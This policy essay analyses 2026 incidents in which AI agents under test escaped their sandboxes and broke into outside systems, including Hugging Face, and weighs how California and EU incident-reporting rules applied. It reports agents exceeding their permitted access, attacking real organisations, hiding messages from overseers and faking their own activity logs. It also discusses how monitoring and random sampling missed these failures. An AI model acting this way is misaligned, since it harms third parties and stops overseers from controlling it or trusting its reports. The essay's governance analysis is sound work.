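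### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models, mainly a research model it didn't intend to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The AI agents running on these models should have had no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents had been leaving notes for each other in a shared internal service since May, much like the hypothetical coding model with its shared folder. A longer technical report from OpenAI gives more detail on how staff responded.

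| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the notes, and sees agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a test in which agents are exchanging notes; the on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and take it offline |
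| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The failure left many traces. Staff noticed the notes at least twice before the break-in, and on June 27 they described the behaviour correctly. But the agents' task was to practise hacking, so staff may have seen the behaviour as a messy form of what the test called for. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know that the notes existed or understand what they meant. Information therefore passed the first three of the seven stages between a failure and a regulator but stalled at the next two, which are recognising its importance and escalating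 it. The July repairs happened to wipe the notes, but by July 8 the agents had found another way to exchange them.

A shorter reporting deadline probably wouldn't have helped, because a deadline starts only when somebody thinks there is something to report, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have thought so. Counted from the June 27 alert, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, in the middle of the break-in, and a 72-hour deadline on June 30, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

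The case also raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the developer's. One team knew in May about behaviour that the people leading the response in July had not heard of. If a law sets a reporting deadline that runs from when "the developer" learns of an event, a company with poor internal communication could argue that it hadn't learned of it yet. A law could prevent this by counting from when any employee whose job includes monitoring or testing models learns of the event.

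OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The test continued on June 27 because nobody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI says it is introducing clearer rules on when to raise a concern and who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Outsiders have not been able to check much of this history. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, investigate the models' behaviour. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that their investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, which left out the late-May sighting. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore knows far more about why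 the agents misbehaved than about why the first warning did not lead to action.

### What Anthropic found when it searched

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, models had got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests.

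Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search, had identified all three incidents by the second day, and published them on July 30. It reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the search, the incidents could easily have stayed unknown, and Anthropic would have had nothing to report under any law.

A wider search found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity and selected 9.2 million for closer review. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. TNW points out that reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can take a search of this size.

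Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why routine monitoring had missed the first three incidents. The company had concentrated on how its own staff used agents, and paid least attention to tests run by outside firms. It monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. If reviewers had read a random fraction *f* of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six bad ones would have been

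1 − (1 − f)^6

A random sample of 1% of the runs, or about 1,400, would have had a 6% chance of including at least one relevant run, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. A random sample of five runs, the minimum for each test in an EU Model Report, would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance. Random samples can reveal common behaviour that a company hasn't recognised, but are a poor way to find something this rare.

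Anthropic's search worked partly because OpenAI had just described models escaping from a test, so Anthropic knew to look for signs that its own models had reached the internet. The search is therefore good evidence that one company's disclosure can help another find similar failures within days, but weaker evidence that a search finds failures nobody has described. A regulator could have achieved much the same result with a template, by asking all developers whether a model under test had ever reached an outside system and requiring them to check their records before answering.

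Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. On July 30 it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed they were in a simulation. By the end of August it described them as a security failure and two alignment problems: the models may have interpreted evidence to fit the belief that nothing was real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On a form due within a week, with a single box for the cause, Anthropic would have written "misconfiguration". Regulators would have needed a later update to learn about the alignment problems.

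Anthropic's August post also describes an internal failure. In February, staff noticed a model in training writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The company discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. A regulator interested in alignment would probably want to know about both problems, but neither looks like a reportable incident under California's law or the EU's.

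### How the incidents came to light

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two more cases in which companies were slow to disclose incidents. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. OpenAI's agents also took over an unused German-language wiki and targeted RubyGems, an online library of software.

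| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI later identified the agents as its own |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | Anthropic's search in July |
| Anthropic model and outside systems | January | Anthropic's wider search, in August |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers |
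| OpenAI agents and RubyGems | May | Outside researchers, in September |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Not stated | OpenAI told the Australian government after a month |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | Not stated | Google told the public when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |

The public didn't learn of any of these incidents through a mandatory report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the same observation about that year's incidents. Officials may have received unpublished reports, so this doesn't prove that the rules produced none.

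These incidents are also a biased sample. They all involved third parties' computers, which gave outsiders a chance to notice, and most came from hacking tests in which developers had turned off some safeguards. Outsiders would have had no such chance if a model had gamed its scores inside one company. So the cases can't show how common alignment failures are or what share of them developers miss. They also can't show that a different rule would have done better, because no similar group of developers was working under one.

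### Why California didn't require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law didn't cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the takeover of the German wiki either.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so only the provision on models that deceive their developer could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the breach against each part of that provision:

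- Did the models deceive OpenAI? They got around its restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it.
- Did it happen outside a test designed to produce the behaviour? Arguably it did, because the test measured hacking skill on a set task and OpenAI hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.
- Did it demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe? This was the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

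Evidence on the first question emerged later. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published its findings on August 26, 16 days after Snow told legislators that the breach fell below the threshold. These findings strengthen the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, although the third part would still be hard to meet.

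The timing shows a basic weakness in the provision. A developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive, and how much the deception adds to catastrophic risk, before an investigation could answer either question. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting exists to produce such information, so the law shouldn't require companies to have it before they report.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That limit makes sense for ordinary hacking, such as a criminal stealing a company's customer list, but it is less justified when a developer's own agents escape from a test and attack another company, which is close to what people had in mind when they worried about losing control of AI.

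California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024 after OpenAI's leaders and others opposed it. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the incidents so far has clearly met the definition California shares with New York and Illinois.

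No US federal law clearly requires developers to report such incidents. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

### What counts as "serious" in the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused no death, injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so it arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

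A second dispute concerns models that nobody outside the company can use. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, notes that the Act excludes research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market. If this exclusion covers everything a model does during a test, the Act's reporting duty doesn't apply to many of the failures that matter most for alignment. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this didn't give companies enough legal certainty.

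OpenAI's handling of the RubyGems incident shows how much the duty depends on a company's own judgement. In September, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claims about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly.

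If OpenAI's account is right, there was perhaps no serious incident. But the researchers disputed the facts, and the company decided what had happened and whether it was serious enough to report. A short compulsory notice would have let the AI Office ask for the records and judge for itself.

The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident on time. The agents used the site for two months to pass messages to each other, in roughly 18,000 posts. Euractiv says that OpenAI didn't report the incident. However, TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report but wouldn't say when. The date matters because the Act requires companies to report "without undue delay". TNW notes that there is no obvious deadline for reporting an incident in which a model does something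 nobody intended but causes no measurable harm.

The EU has been more successful at following up on incidents it knew about. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient. The Office sent both companies requests for information, including on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information. For a large developer, that is a much stronger reason to answer fully than New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first failure to report.

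The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025. The events of 2026 suggest that such a template helps mainly after a company has decided to file. A template could do more by including the question Arnold and Llerena raise about whether, before the breach, OpenAI had seen similar incidents that should have made it aware of the risk. If a form had required an answer backed by a search of internal records, OpenAI would have had to find the late-May sighting and explain what happened to it.

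### Testing the proposals on the incidents

As well as calling for changes to SB 53, OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to TNW. An advantage of this trigger is that it's fairly factual, since staff wouldn't have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI has also introduced an internal framework meant to speed up its reporting. But around the time of the request, researchers said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company hadn't disclosed.

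GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of cases that are serious enough and rules on what data developers must keep. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report information that is unexpected, reveals a safety or security failure, or shows advanced abilities in dangerous fields. They would also require developers to report stolen models and loss of control, even if nobody is harmed.

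The table applies these triggers to three episodes from 2026. Answers without a named source are plausible readings of the proposals, none of which has become law in this form.

| What triggers a report | The notes and internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May | The Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's first three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's current law | No | No, according to the state | No, according to Mission Local |
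| OpenAI's proposal: a model gets around security controls | The internet access, but perhaps not the notes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| GovAI's proposal: incidents and near misses, including in testing and training | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Arnold and Llerena's proposal: unexpected information or a safety failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's trigger would miss some important cases because it applies only when a model defeats a control. The agents could leave their first notes using access that OpenAI had given them. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open by mistake, so they had no barrier to get around. A better trigger might be a model reaching a system or communicating in a way its developer didn't intend, whether or not it defeated a control.

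None of these triggers would have guaranteed a report in May, because staff would still have had to recognise that the rule applied. The broader proposals make this easier because they require less judgement. Engineers can usually tell whether a behaviour was unexpected, but few can judge whether it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

Two of GovAI's less prominent recommendations also look useful in light of these incidents. One is to require developers to preserve data. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the records. The other is to make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced an attack by an autonomous agent on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own tests until July 20, and the agents on the German wiki went untraced for two months.

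GovAI also wants regulators to make sure that companies fix the problems and that other developers hear about them. Anthropic's search is a good argument for telling other developers, since it began only because OpenAI had spoken publicly. If OpenAI had told only a state agency that kept the report confidential, Anthropic might not have searched until much later. Regulators could protect trade secrets and still send a short warning to every developer.

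### Would there be too many reports?

The main practical objection to broader rules is that they could give officials too many trivial reports. Judging by Anthropic's figures, this seems to depend on what a company must confirm before it reports. In its wider search, the company selected 9.2 million records for closer review and confirmed four incidents. A duty to report every suspicious record would be useless, but if the rules had required reports of confirmed access to outside systems, the company would have filed four since January.

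After its July incidents, Anthropic checked recent internal tests and found several near misses, in which models had taken advantage of badly configured environments without compromising anything outside them. An official probably doesn't need a separate notice for each near miss, but would benefit from a periodic list showing how many there were and what they had in common. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar arrangement, with brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed ones for a few. They would also accept a simple notice first and the details later when a fast, full report would distract staff from fixing the problem.

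Overload is also a problem inside companies. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In cep's analysis, Küsters cautions that detecting a known incident afterwards is different from raising a useful alarm beforehand, because real cases are so rare. A monitor that caught all six of Anthropic's bad runs but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have raised about 1,410 false alarms, so only about one alert in 236 would have been real. Staff who had already dismissed hundreds of false alarms might well dismiss a real one.

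This is a reason for regulators to ask how a developer handles its alerts as well as how many incidents it reports. A company could log each alert it dismissed with a one-sentence reason, and an inspector could check some of the entries after an incident elsewhere. Such a log at OpenAI would presumably have included the June 27 decision.

In a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues list how California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks. Broader reporting makes this choice more urgent, because an agency that receives 50 notices a year needs staff who can identify the two that are alarming.

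### Would the rules punish candour?

Companies that disclose more can also attract scrutiny that quieter competitors avoid. OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators in, and California's attorney general is now investigating the company. Anthropic searched its records without being told to, and then received questions from Brussels about what it found. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, cooperative companies will face more scrutiny than uncooperative ones.

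But MLex reports that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September, not only to the two that had spoken up. OpenAI's candour also had limits, since outside researchers exposed the German wiki and RubyGems incidents before the company discussed them publicly. OpenAI has apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and accepts that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

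GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. The incidents suggest that protection should depend on prompt, voluntary disclosure. Anthropic would be a good candidate for protection over its first three incidents, because it told its testing partner and began notifying the affected organisations within four days of starting its search. A developer that waited a month, or admitted an incident only after a journalist called, would have a much weaker claim.

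Arnold and Llerena also warn, in line with economic models of disclosure, that companies will assess risks less if the law requires them to report their findings but sets no minimum for the assessment. Such a rule would make Anthropic's voluntary search less attractive, unless every frontier developer had to run a similar one.
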